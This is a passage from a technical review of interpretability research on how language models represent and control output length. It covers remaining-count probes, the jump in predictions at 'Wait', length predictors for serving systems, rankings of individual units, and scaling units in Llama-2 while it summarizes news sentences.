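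The 15 failures of the natural-language probes are harder to interpret. GSM8K was the hardest dataset to transfer to, with two successes in six attempts. Llama's OpenThoughts-1k probe scored 107.9 there, against 70.2 for the constant median. A probe that predicted 100 tokens too many at every position would also fail this test, even though its direction would track the remaining count perfectly. Refitting only the constant term and scale on the new dataset would show whether the direction had failed.

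The success rate was 7 of 12 for Llama, 4 of 8 for Mistral and 18 of 24 for Olmo. Merzouk and colleagues calculate very small p-values for the difference between natural and synthetic training data, but warn that cases with the same training set are not independent.

### The jump at "Wait"

Reasoning models sometimes output "Wait" and then revise what they have just written. If the Remaining Count Probe tracks how much work is left, its prediction should rise at that point, which the countdown and the constant median can never do.

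Merzouk and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, because the larger models rarely made mistakes on GSM8K. They found 55 instances of "Wait" in 45 of the 1,287 answers. At "Wait", the probe's prediction rose by an average of 72.8 tokens from the token before, and it rose in 95% of cases. For comparison, they took 5,500 other tokens from similar positions in answers where the probe had similar errors. The average change at those tokens was −0.7, close to the −1 expected from a perfect probe. Of 7,938 distinct tokens in the answers, "Wait" had the largest average rise.

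However, the comparison tokens were not "Wait", so Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations. The model's state may reflect the discovery of a mistake and the work needed to fix it, or the probe may have learned a weight for the word "Wait" because long stretches of text tend to follow it in the probe's training data.

In the printed example, the prediction jumps from 71 to 277 and stays above 190 for the next six tokens. A weight on the current token alone would not have this lasting effect, but attention can carry information about the presence of "Wait" to later positions. The probe was still far off in this example, since about 800 tokens remained. Of the 55 instances, 53 came from the quarter of answers with the largest errors.

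One could separate the explanations by inserting "Wait" into answers that need no correction. Another test would be to compare instances of "Wait" that precede a long revision with instances where the model finishes quickly. The word is the same in both cases, so something else would have to cause any difference in the size of the jump. Merzouk and colleagues hope to detect reasoning that only looks like reconsideration, and the jump would not help with this if any "Wait" could trigger it.

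### Predictors for serving systems

Much of the earlier work aimed to improve how requests to a model are scheduled. A serving system handles many requests together, and short ones can have to wait for long ones. If a scheduler has a forecast of each answer's length, it can run the short requests first or group requests of similar length. Many systems get the forecast from a separate small model that reads the prompt. In *Don't Stop Me Now*, Shahout, Malach and colleagues (2024) instead used the activations of the model being served. According to Merzouk and colleagues, Shahout's team fed activations from intermediate layers to a small nonlinear classifier that predicted which range the remaining length fell into.

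*When Will the Tokens End?* (Piotrowski, Bystroński and colleagues, 2025) asked whether hidden states carry information about the remaining length of the output. According to Merzouk and colleagues, Piotrowski's team used nonlinear networks to predict the number of remaining tokens at each position. One of these networks treated the layers as nodes in a graph.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, combined the states at all the prompt's tokens. They gave more weight to tokens at which the model was uncertain about what would come next. If $H_i$ is the entropy of the prediction at token $i$, a measure of that uncertainty, the combined state is

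$$h = \sum_i w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{H_i}}{\sum_j e^{H_j}}.$$

Two tokens with entropies of 0.5 and 2.5 would get weights of 0.12 and 0.88. A small trained network then turns $h$ into probabilities for 20 ranges of length and forecasts the average length, weighted by those probabilities.

For Qwen2.5-7B, this method had an average error of 103.5 tokens across three kinds of task. Using only the last prompt token, as the Completion Length Probe does, gave an error of 126.6, and a plain average over all the tokens gave 155.4. The last token is therefore convenient to probe but not necessarily the best choice, at least for long and complicated prompts. Xie and colleagues compare their method with seven other predictors but not with a constant guess. That comparison would be useful because some of the seven have errors above 700 tokens, and a constant guess might do better.

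In *OUTLETS*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a length predictor on the states of a draft network, the small network used in speculative decoding. The draft network proposes several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, which saves time. They argue that the draft network's states suit length prediction better because it learns to anticipate more than the next token. The draft network builds on the large model's states from three depths, but training adapts it to the length target, so the predictor's accuracy is weaker evidence about what the large model represents than the accuracy of a linear probe on frozen activations.

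### Whether the forecast is a plan

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that models plan properties of the whole answer, including its length, by the time they have processed the prompt. They trained small probes with one hidden layer on the prompt's activations and generated the answers with greedy decoding. For chat models, the predicted lengths correlated strongly with the actual ones. The correlation was weaker for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Correlations stayed positive when the researchers applied a probe to another dataset, and results were better for larger models within a family.

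Dong and colleagues report in their appendix that they also cut answers off before the end and recorded the activations at the cut to get more training examples. They kept each original answer in the same split as its shortened versions, which suggests that the test data contain both. If so, part of the correlation reflects how easy it is to recognize a nearly finished answer, which is not evidence of a plan formed before the first token.

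The more basic objection is that a probe can predict length even if the model has not planned it. To answer a question, a model has to represent the topic and the kind of answer needed, and these predict length. The method of Xie and colleagues also predicted the lengths of answers by GPT-4 and Claude 2, with errors of 87.3 and 68.3 tokens respectively, lower than those of the seven other methods compared. OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of these models, so the activations must have come from some other network. That network had no plan for what GPT-4 would write, but its representation of the prompt was enough to make a useful prediction.

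Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for their own findings because neither their probing nor their steering shows that the model uses the forecast of remaining length. A useful comparison would predict the number of tokens remaining in the same answers from the activations of the model that wrote them and from those of another, equally capable model. If the first set of predictions were more accurate, that would suggest the activations of the model that wrote the answers contain information about length beyond what the question provides.

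Dong and colleagues also asked models to estimate the length of their answers in tokens before writing them. Base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the lengths of the earlier greedy answers, and most chat models did only slightly better. Dong and colleagues interpret the gap between these estimates and the probes' predictions as a lack of self-awareness. It could also arise because asking for an estimate changes the prompt and may change the answer, or because models have little training in expressing lengths in tokens.

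### Why the layers seem to disagree

Moon and colleagues could read the elapsed count well from the second layer's attention output. Dong and colleagues predicted the length of an answer before it was written, and their predictions were weak in early layers and best in the middle of the network. Merzouk and colleagues trained separate Remaining Count Probes on each layer of Qwen3-4B and saw most of the improvement in the middle third. They also report that Shahout and colleagues found layers 8 to 15 most informative.

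*LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities in the same model. The paper is mainly about training models to obey length instructions, but it includes a linear probing experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. The probes predicted an answer's final length from the activations at its first token and again from those at its last. The first prediction is a forecast, while the second needs only the elapsed count, because $T$ equals $t$ when the answer is complete.

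At the last token, the correlation between predicted and actual length was already high in layer 2. At the first token, it was negligible in the shallow layers and rose sharply around layer 10. The same pattern appeared in the original model and in the versions with additional training.

The studies therefore agree more closely than one would expect from their layer numbers. As the previous section explained, a single attention layer can turn the number of preceding tokens into an activation. A forecast of the answer's length depends on the request in the prompt, which the model needs several layers to interpret. Computing the remaining count requires both the number of preceding tokens and the forecast, so a probe for it should improve at the layer where the forecast becomes available, as it does in the layer-by-layer results for Qwen3-4B.

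The experiment is small, with only 100 prompts for vectors of 3,584 numbers. Every prompt specified a target length between 128 and 512 words. Zhang and colleagues used the actual length as the label to probe the model's own behaviour rather than its understanding of the instruction. This does not fully separate the two, because a model that roughly follows its instructions writes longer answers for higher targets. The signal that becomes readable around layer 10 may be the target length given in the prompt.

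They also report only correlations, which don't show how large the errors are. For example, predictions that were always half the true length would correlate perfectly with it.

### Choices in training such a probe

The target determines how much each error counts in training. Wen and colleagues predict the logarithm of the length because otherwise a few very long answers can dominate training. On that scale, predicting 200 tokens instead of 100 is about as bad as predicting 2,000 instead of 1,000. With squared error in tokens, the second mistake counts 100 times as much. Merzouk and colleagues train their probes on squared error in tokens, which favours predicting the mean, but score them by absolute error, which favours the median. This slightly disadvantages their probes when lengths are skewed.

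A probe's score also depends on how its errors are averaged. Merzouk and colleagues count every token equally, while Wen and colleagues count every answer equally, so the two papers' errors are not directly comparable even where they use the same model. If a probe is off by 2 tokens throughout a 10-token answer and by 20 tokens throughout a 90-token answer, its average error is 18.2 tokens by the first method and 11 by the second.

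The meaning of a probe's score depends on the baseline it is compared with. A probe that predicts output length from the prompt should beat both a constant guess and a predictor that uses the prompt's surface features. A probe that predicts the number of tokens remaining should also beat a countdown, and preferably a predictor that uses the unfinished text.

A probe's error can fall somewhat during the answer even if it picks up no new information, so a fall alone is not enough to show that it does. The error in Wen and colleagues falls from 80.6 tokens before the answer to 67.6 during it on one set of conversations, and Xie and colleagues report a fall from 95.2 to 80.9 on one type of task. An exact countdown from an initial forecast adds no new information, yet for Llama on OpenThoughts-1k its error during the answer was 129.1 tokens, compared with 141.7 for the forecast itself. If a forecast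 is too short, the countdown reaches zero early and stays there, so its error shrinks as the true remaining count falls towards zero.

The split has to keep all the answers to a prompt together, as well as all the tokens of an answer, as in the previous section. Xie and colleagues, who sampled four answers per prompt in one part of their data, used the official splits of their source datasets so that no test prompt appeared in training. A split can also make the test harder than it looks if the two parts differ, as they clearly do in Merzouk and colleagues' split of MMLU-Pro. They trained on the first 10,000 questions and evaluated on the last 2,256, and Llama reached the token limit on 4.8% of the training questions and 14% of the evaluation questions.

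When an answer is cut off at the token limit, its full length $T$ is unknown. If an answer that would have run to 3,000 tokens is cut off at 1,024 and labeled as if it ended there, the label at token 24 is 1,000 instead of 2,976, and the probe learns to underestimate how many tokens remain. Merzouk and colleagues therefore exclude such answers, which removes less than 0.5% of Llama's answers on GSM8K, 14 to 16% on MATH and 31 to 37.5% on OpenThoughts-1k. Dong and colleagues exclude incomplete answers and those over 1,000 tokens, and Wen and colleagues exclude those over 2,048.

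The resulting scores apply only to answers that end within the limit. They do not measure whether activations early in an answer can predict that it will exceed the limit, which would be the most useful information for a scheduler. A cut-off answer still shows that $T$ is greater than 1,024. Survival analysis, which statisticians developed for studies that end before every outcome is known, can use that fact without assigning the answer a made-up length.

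## Ranking individual units by how well they track length

A probe that reads thousands of activations at once does not show whether any single unit tracks length. The clearest example of a single unit tracking length is in Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016), *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, which predates transformers. They studied LSTM translation systems, in which an encoder stores the source sentence as a vector of cell values and a decoder writes the translation starting from that vector. Earlier statistical systems favoured short translations, and their builders had to tune a correction. Shi and colleagues wanted to know how the LSTM systems matched the length of human translations without one.

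### A counter in a four-unit network

The first experiment used a network small enough to inspect completely. It had four hidden units and learned to copy strings of a's and b's from 2,500 random examples of up to nine letters.

One of the four units works as a counter. Its value falls by about 1 for each letter the encoder reads, so a seven-letter string may leave it at −6.99. It then rises by about 1 for each letter the decoder writes, and the decoder outputs EOS when the value reaches zero. After $t$ letters of an $n$-letter copy, the value is about $t - n$, or minus the number of letters left to write. This works because a copy's length is known before the decoder writes anything.

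The steps are not exactly 1, and this shows on long strings. The network sometimes confused an a with a b on new strings of up to 14 letters, but it always got the length right. When given 28 b's, it wrote 27. A small mismatch between the steps can explain both results. For example, if the unit falls by 0.97 per letter read and rises by 1 per letter written, it will be at −13.58 after reading 14 letters and −27.16 after reading 28. The nearest whole numbers of letters are 14 and 27. Shi and colleagues did not test whether altering the unit changes the length, but a network that relies on a slightly inaccurate counter would be expected to make this mistake.

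### Choosing among a thousand units

The full translation system had two layers of 1,000 LSTM units, trained on 12 million English–French sentence pairs. Shi and colleagues ran test sentences through the encoder, recorded the cell values at 143,379 tokens, and fitted linear models to predict the number of words read so far from those values. With all 1,000 units of the second layer, $R^2$ was 0.981. The best single unit in that layer, number 109, reached 0.894, and units 109 and 334 together reached 0.936.

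These scores measure how well the encoder tracks the length of the source sentence, not of the output. For the decoder, Shi and colleagues plot the two units during one sample translation, next to the probability of EOS, which jumps from about $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ and then to 0.998. They conclude that the two units contribute to the decision to stop but do not form a simple switch. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the curves without changing either unit's activation.

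The researchers chose sets of units in three ways. Ranking by individual score predicts length from each unit separately and keeps the units with the highest $R^2$. Greedy search starts with the best unit and repeatedly adds whichever unit most raises the $R^2$ of the whole set. Beam search keeps several good sets at each size and extends each one. Testing every possible set of ten would take more than $10^{23}$ fits, whereas greedy search needs fewer than 10,000.

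| How the ten units were chosen | $R^2$, first layer | $R^2$, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Individual score | 0.868 | 0.947 |
| Greedy search | 0.968 | 0.957 |
| Beam search | 0.969 | 0.958 |

In the first layer, the ten units that track length best individually track it much less well as a group than the ten that greedy search finds. A made-up example with three units shows how this can happen.

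| Elapsed count | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Units A and B each have an $R^2$ of 0.56, and unit C has an $R^2$ of 0. A ranking by individual score picks A and B, which together still score 0.56 because B repeats A. Greedy search picks A and then C. Unit C does not track the count by itself, but it matches the error in A, so subtracting C from A gives the count exactly.

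Greedy search can also miss the best set, because it never drops a unit once it has chosen it. In the second layer of the translation system, the best set of six that beam search found includes unit 928, but the best set of seven leaves it out and adds units 433 and 663.

### Counting without the right length

In *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018) found similar units in a network that does not translate. They trained LSTMs to read a sequence of fixed length and then name its middle token, which requires keeping track of position. In a network with 100 hidden units and sequences of 300 tokens, the whole cell state predicted the number of tokens read with an $R^2$ of 0.998. The best single units, 77 and 61, scored 0.919 and 0.901.

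In the example that Liu and colleagues plot, both units rise steadily until the token to be remembered and then drop to nearly zero. A unit with exactly this shape would have an $R^2$ of only about 0.2 over all 300 steps, so the high scores probably cover only the steps up to the middle. The units seem to count up to an event that matters for the task and then stop, so a ranking over the wrong stretch of text could miss them.

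Even when a unit tracks length well, the model may not give the correct length the highest probability. An exact search by Stahlberg and Byrne, which finds the single most probable translation, returned an empty one for up to half the sentences in a test. This earlier result conflicts with what Shi and colleagues expected in their 2020 paper on empty translations, that counting units would keep EOS improbable until the right moment.

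An empty translation can be more probable than a correct one even when EOS is a very unlikely first token. In one German-to-English transformer, EOS had an average log-probability of −9.41 as the first token, or about 1 in 12,000. Tokens in a correct translation averaged −0.51, so a 20-token translation totals −10.2, or about 1 in 27,000. Greedy decoding avoids the empty translation because it compares only the candidates for the next token, and some word is more probable than EOS at the first step. Output length therefore depends on the search method as well as on any length tracking inside the network.

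### The 5,120 coordinates of Llama-2

Shi's team found an almost perfect counter in the copying network and a unit with an $R^2$ of 0.894 in the translation network, so Moon and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the team failed to find single units related to length. Moon and colleagues may have been thinking of the larger network, where Shi's team did not find a single unit that tracked length perfectly. Dalvi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both cite the 2016 paper for its length-tracking neurons.

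The single units that Moon and colleagues found in Llama-2-13B-Chat are much weaker predictors of length. They trained a separate small network on each of the 5,120 coordinates of the second layer's attention output to predict the elapsed count. The table identifies the best five units by number, with each unit's $R^2$ in brackets. The last column repeats the score of a probe that uses all 5,120 coordinates.

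| Model and prompt | Best five units | Average of best 30 | All units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, No-constraint | 2,100 (0.11), 110 (0.10), 435 (0.09), 3,499 (0.07), 190 (0.07) | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| Original, Length | 2,100 (0.14), 110 (0.10), 435 (0.06), 321 (0.05), 1,411 (0.05) | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Original, Priming | 371 (0.38), 2,741 (0.32), 1,380 (0.23), 4,698 (0.19), 4,554 (0.18) | 0.08 | 0.99 |
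| Fine-tuned, No-constraint | 2,741 (0.42), 1,380 (0.35), 371 (0.34), 4,698 (0.28), 2,282 (0.26) | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned, Length | 1,380 (0.39), 371 (0.38), 2,741 (0.37), 4,372 (0.28), 4,698 (0.25) | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned, Priming | 371 (0.40), 2,741 (0.39), 1,380 (0.34), 4,372 (0.31), 1,419 (0.26) | 0.21 | 0.99 |

Chance is unlikely to explain even the weakest of these scores. Moon and colleagues had 1,300 to 3,100 validation examples, and with that many, the highest $R^2$ among 5,120 units unrelated to length would be roughly 0.01.

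Without a length constraint, the best unit explains 11% of the variance in the elapsed count and the whole vector explains 96%. Most of the readable information must therefore come from combining units. How many are needed depends on how their errors are related. Suppose that each of $n$ units carries the count plus its own independent error, and that each alone has an $R^2$ of $r$. Their average then has

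$$R^2 = \frac{n r}{1 + (n-1) r}.$$

With $r = 0.06$, the average for the best 30 units, 30 units together would reach 0.66, and reaching 0.96 would take about 376. On this assumption, the code is spread over hundreds of coordinates, and unit 2,100 is just the one where it is most visible.

But the errors may not be independent. If they resemble those of units A and C in the toy example, a handful of units could be enough, and some of them might have individual scores near zero. The table doesn't show which is the case, because Moon and colleagues report results only for single units and whole vectors. They could find out by adding units one at a time and plotting the $R^2$ of the growing set, as Shi's team did.

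Llama-2's units unsurprisingly score lower than the LSTM's. An LSTM updates each cell value with its own multiplication and addition, so each cell can keep a running total. The coordinates of an attention output have no separate update of this kind, since each is a sum over all the heads.

### Does prompting act like fine-tuning?

Units 371, 2,741 and 1,380 are the top three for the Priming prompt in the original model and for all three prompts after fine-tuning. The same three units out of 5,120 would almost never come up by chance. Moon and colleagues take the match as a sign that in-context learning, in which a model adapts to its prompt without changing its weights, works like implicit fine-tuning. They also say that the units become more "active" under Priming, but the measured increase is in $R^2$, which can be high even when a unit's activations are small.

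The rest of the table does not fit the fine-tuning comparison well. The Length prompt also gives the model a number, yet its top three units are the same as without a constraint, and their scores hardly change. If in-context length information acted like fine-tuning, the Length prompt should have moved the ranking at least part of the way.

In the original model, Priming goes with higher scores for a few units and no gain for the rest. The best five units under Priming have scores that add up to 1.30, and all 30 add up to about 2.4, so the other 25 average roughly 0.04, compared with 0.05 without a constraint. After fine-tuning, the other 25 units under Priming average about 0.18, so fine-tuning strengthens the signal in many more units.

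A simpler explanation for the shared units is that the probes may have learned from similar sets of summaries, since Priming and fine-tuning both bring the summaries closer to the reference lengths. Investigators could rule this out by feeding the same fixed summaries through both models with every prompt and recomputing the scores. If units 371, 2,741 and 1,380 still rose only with Priming or fine-tuning, the change would be in the model's activations rather than in the texts. Even that result would show only that the two methods affect the same units, not that they work in the same way.

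### Units that track position in the text

A unit that correlates with the elapsed count may really track absolute position, which counts the prompt's tokens as well. Neurons of this kind are common in some models. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for them in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's feed-forward neurons output either zero or a positive number, so each one is either off or on. For each neuron, they measured how much knowing the position reveals about whether it is on. If $f_i$ is how often the neuron is on at position $i$, $f$ is how often it is on overall, and $N$ is the number of positions (2,048), the mutual information is

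$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_i \log\frac{f_i}{f} + (1-f_i)\log\frac{1-f_i}{1-f}\right].$$

A neuron whose activity doesn't depend on position scores 0. One that is always on in the first half of the text and always off in the second scores $\log 2$, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Voita and colleagues kept neurons that scored above 0.05 on a mix of encyclopedia articles, maths and code.

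Some of these neurons depend on position alone. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switch on and off in regular bands. Their patterns are shifted copies of one another that together cover every position, with none of the ten redundant. Voita and colleagues found no banded neurons in the larger models, which rely on looser patterns, such as neurons that are active only before a certain position. They also trained a 125-million-parameter model without any position signal, and it developed strong positional neurons but no banded ones.

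In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used the same test on copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting weights. They found that position neurons were concentrated in the first three layers and that some had close counterparts in the other copies.

OPT and GPT-2 add a learned vector for each absolute position to the token embeddings, while Llama models use rotary encoding, as *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) notes. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) reports that probes for absolute position had an $R^2$ of 0.99 in the early layers of a model with absolute encoding, but only 0.06 to 0.32 across the layers of one with rotary encoding. But these models were encoders without causal attention, which Llama has, so the position signal in Llama can be much stronger.

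An investigator can tell a position unit from one that tracks the answer's length by varying the length of the prompt while holding the elapsed count fixed. For example, they could put 100 tokens of irrelevant text before the instruction, force the model to write the same answer, and read the unit at the tenth answer token again. The table shows three quantities that the unit might follow. The last is the share of attention the answer would get if attention were spread evenly, and a model could work out a count from it.

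| Prompt tokens | Elapsed count | Absolute position | Answer's share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 130 | 10 | 140 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.40 |

From the first row to the second, a unit that tracks the elapsed count stays constant, one that tracks absolute position rises, and one that tracks the attention share falls. From the first row to the third, all three rise, so a test that never changes the prompt cannot distinguish them.

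Moon and colleagues report no such test for their single units. Their prompts varied in length because the source sentences did, but this variation may not be enough to separate elapsed count from absolute position. As an invented example, suppose that elapsed counts are spread evenly from 1 to 20 (variance 33) and that prompt lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of 8 tokens (variance 64). A unit that tracked absolute position perfectly would then have an $R^2$ of 33/(33 + 64) = 0.34 on the elapsed count, close to unit 371's 0.38. The whole vector's 0.99 is harder to explain by position alone. The vector must contain either the elapsed count or enough information about both position and prompt length to compute it.

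Testing a unit on answers with several sentences would further narrow down what it tracks. Each of Moon and colleagues' summaries is a single sentence, so the token count is the same for the answer and the current sentence. With several sentences, a unit that tracks the current sentence would reset at each full stop.

### How a ranking can mislead

Redundancy makes a unit's rank a poor guide to its importance. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates among neurons that recur across GPT-2 models, including 105 that respond to the start of the text. They suggest that several neurons might compute the same feature with separate errors, making them more accurate together. They also think neurons that look alike on common inputs may differ on rare ones. If ten near-identical units track the count, a ranking by individual score puts all ten at the top, while greedy search may pick one and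 ignore the other nine, so neither method shows which units matter to the model.

Rankings based on a linear probe's weights have a related problem. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights may split the weight between duplicate units, and both can then rank below a weaker unit that has no duplicate. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) uses an elastic net, a combined penalty that allows for neurons working in groups. It reports that verbs are spread over many neurons and interjections over fewer. Since this spread varies between properties within a network, it has to be measured for length.

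The quality of the probe can also be mistaken for the quality of the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three ways to rank the 768 coordinates in Google's multilingual BERT. They looked for properties such as tense and gender in nine languages, which gave 156 combinations of language, property and layer. The first method ranked coordinates by a linear probe's weights. The second used greedy search with a probe that assumes bell-shaped distributions. The third used no probe and ranked each coordinate by how much its average differed between values of a property, such as past and present tense.

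They then tested each ranking with both probes. In about half of the combinations, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best units. A high score for "the top 50 units" may therefore reflect the probe more than the units. The remedy is to use the same probe for every ranking and to include a random and a reversed ranking for comparison.

As another control, Gurnee and colleagues compared their neurons with the coordinates of a randomly rotated version of the same layer. This would also be useful for the coordinates of an attention output. Moon and colleagues could rotate the 5,120 coordinates at random and rank the new ones. If the best rotated coordinate predicted the elapsed count as well as unit 371 does, unit 371 would not be special.

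A unit can also rank at the top without affecting the output. Antverg and Belinkov set the top-ranked units of BERT to zero and checked its word predictions. In the second layer, they could usually zero about 400 of the 768 units before the error rate rose, and in some cases zeroing the lowest-ranked units affected the predictions more than zeroing the highest-ranked. This does not prove that the top units had no effect. When they instead shifted 50 top-ranked units towards the average for the other gender in Spanish, 37% of the predictions became the right word in the wrong gender, while zeroing the same 50 produced none of these errors.

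The ranking made without a probe did best in this second test, though it had usually come behind the other two at predicting the property. So the units that best predict a property are not always the ones that change the output most. Moon and colleagues therefore also scaled their top units, which lengthened or shortened the summaries in some models. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) skips the correlation step and selects neurons by their effect on the length of a model's reasoning.

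## Scaling and ablating units to change output length

The next step is to change a unit while the model writes, because a high $R^2$ does not establish that the unit affects length. The investigator chooses which units to change, at which token positions and by what factor, and which other units to change for comparison. The model writes answers with and without the change. The investigator should measure length and quality on the same answers, because a damaged model may also write more or less than usual.

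### What multiplying a unit does

Suppose a unit has the value $a$ and the investigator multiplies it by $c$. A coordinate of the attention output goes straight into the residual stream, so the stream changes along that coordinate by

$$ca - a = (c-1)\,a.$$

For a unit with a value of 0.2, the changes are as follows.

| Factor | New value | Change to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | +1.8 |
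| 5 | 1.0 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| −5 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| −10 | −2.0 | −2.2 |

A factor of 0 changes the unit's value in the same direction as −10 but only one-eleventh as far, and it is the only factor in the table that ablates the unit. With any other factor, the unit keeps all its information, since dividing by the factor recovers the original value. But later layers have fixed weights, so they respond to the scaled value as if it were a normal one. For example, if the unit rises by 0.02 with every token, it reaches 0.2 at the tenth token. Multiplying it by 10 gives 2.0, the value it would normally have at the hundredth token.

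Scaling can make a unit seem more important than it normally is. Suppose ten units each have the value $v$ and a later layer adds them up to get $10v$. Ablating one unit reduces the total by 10%, to $9v$. Multiplying that unit by 10 instead nearly doubles the total, to $19v$, and multiplying it by −10 reverses the total's sign, giving $-v$. Scaling the unit can therefore have a large effect even though the model could work without it.

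A unit's $R^2$ ranking doesn't predict whether scaling it will lengthen or shorten the output. For example, a unit equal to $0.02t$ and a unit equal to $0.4 - 0.02t$ both track the elapsed count $t$ perfectly, and both equal 0.2 at the tenth token. Multiplying by 10 raises each to 2.0, which corresponds to token 100 on the first unit's scale and token −80 on the second's. Scaling several top-ranked units by the same factor may therefore push the model's count in opposite directions.

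Setting a unit to zero can do more than remove the count. If a unit moves between 2.0 and 2.2 during an answer, zeroing it also shifts the residual stream by about 2, ten times the unit's normal range. Setting it to its average of 2.1 removes the count with hardly any shift. Multiplying this unit by 10 adds about 19 at every position, and only a small part of that varies with the count. Any effect on length would then probably come from the constant part, which makes the intervention nearly the same as steering.

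### The experiment on Llama-2

Moon and colleagues scaled units in the second layer's attention output while Llama-2-13B-Chat shortened news sentences. They compared scaling the $k$ units with the highest individual $R^2$ with scaling the $k$ units with the lowest, for values of $k$ including 1 and 10. They name scaling factors of 5, 10, −5 and −10, with 1 leaving the model unchanged. Because they discuss no result for a factor of 0, which would ablate the units, their results bear on whether the units can control length but not on whether the model needs them.

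They scaled the units at every answer position but not in the prompt. Scaling only at the first answer token did not control length. This is expected if attention recomputes the elapsed count at every token, because correct counts would soon replace a single false one.

To measure length, Moon and colleagues used the compression ratio, the number of tokens in the summary divided by the number in the source. Their score ΔCR is the model's ratio minus the reference summary's ratio:

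$$\Delta\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\text{summary length} - \text{reference length}}{\text{source length}}.$$

A positive ΔCR means the summary is longer than the reference. They measured quality with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the series has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the usual form of the score is $2L/(m+n)$.

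The sentence about the Armenian midfielder has 22 words, and its reference summary has 9. The table gives the lengths that Moon and colleagues report for the ten best units with the Priming prompt. The other two columns are based on the printed texts and count words instead of tokens.

| Factor | Words in summary | ΔCR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | −0.14 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 6 | −0.14 | 0.40 |
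| 1 | 7 | −0.09 | 0.63 |
| −5 | 10 | +0.05 | 0.84 |
| −10 | 19 | +0.45 | 0.64 |

Scaling by the positive factors removes one word from the summary and swaps the positions of two others. Scaling by −10 produces the source sentence without its first three words. This near-copy hardly summarizes anything, but it contains the whole reference, so its ROUGE-L is slightly higher than that of the unscaled summary. The score is highest at −5, where the length is closest to that of the reference. A better ROUGE-L can therefore result from the change in length, and Moon and colleagues attribute the improvements they saw to closer alignment with the reference length.

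The near-copy also suggests that the units may affect how readily the model copies from the source. In this task the model shortens a sentence by leaving words out, so a longer output is also one that copies more of the source.

### Prompts and fine-tuning

The units gave the most control with the Priming prompt, which was the most specific of the three about length. Scaling only the best unit was enough to change ΔCR consistently. Positive factors shortened the summaries, negative factors lengthened them, and larger factors in either direction had a larger effect. ROUGE-L continued to improve even at a factor of 10.

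These directions fit the idea of a clock that starts at zero. Multiplying it by 10 makes it run fast, so the model stops early, and multiplying it by −10 makes it run backwards. If this is right, an ablation test, which multiplies by 0, should stop the clock and lengthen the summaries.

With the No-constraint and Length prompts, however, positive factors did not shorten the summaries, and ROUGE-L fell slightly at 10 and −10. Moon and colleagues think Priming works better because it involves stronger length units. But an effect in only one direction could also mean that negative factors disrupt the model in a general way and it then starts copying.

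Scaling the Priming units (371, 2,741 and 1,380) during a No-constraint run would help distinguish these explanations. If positive factors shortened the summaries, the choice of units would be the problem. If they did not, the prompt would seem to change how the model uses these units.

After fine-tuning on the summarization data, scaling changed length in both directions with all three prompts. Large factors lowered ROUGE-L with the Priming prompt, because the unscaled summaries were already nearly the right length and any change moved them away from it. Moon and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens the model's reliance on the top units. Fine-tuning could instead have made the units' activations larger. A factor of 10 would then change the residual stream more, even if later layers used the units exactly as before. Comparing activation sizes before and after fine-tuning would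 settle this.

The pattern does not seem to depend on greedy decoding. Using the Priming prompt, Moon and colleagues found consistent results when they used beam search with three candidate summaries and when they sampled from the ten most probable tokens.

### When −10 shortens the answer

Two other examples from Moon and colleagues contradict the rule that negative factors lengthen summaries. In one, the unscaled model summarizes a 35-word sentence about a cricket captain in nine words. With the ten best units multiplied by −10, it writes only "S." In the other, the unscaled model reduces a 14-word sentence about a pipeline in Egypt to nine words, and the model scaled by −10 writes "AssBlewUpNatGasPipEgy." Moon and colleagues acknowledge that extreme factors can end a summary abnormally early or remove its spaces.

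A study that reported only word counts would record both failures as a reduction of eight words, but only the cricket summary is really short. The string about the pipeline counts as one word, but it contains fragments of seven of the nine words in the unscaled summary and probably takes about as many tokens as an ordinary short summary.

The model may break down because scaling the units changes the residual stream too much. Each later block rescales the stream to a standard size before using it. If the stream has a size of 10 and scaling adds 30 along a new coordinate, the total is about 32, and rescaling shrinks everything else to about a third of its usual strength. The model then loses information about the topic and grammar as well as the length. Moon and colleagues do not report how large their changes were relative to the stream, so this explanation is a guess.

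An average can hide such failures. The midfielder summary at −10 has a ΔCR of +0.45, the cricket summary −0.14 and the pipeline summary −0.50. Their average is −0.06, which looks like good control of length, although one summary is a near-copy and the other two are unusable. The average of the absolute differences is 0.37, compared with 0.08 for the unscaled summaries. Three examples chosen for the paper don't represent the 1,000 test sentences, but they show why a study should report the spread of lengths as well as the average.

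### How people rated the summaries

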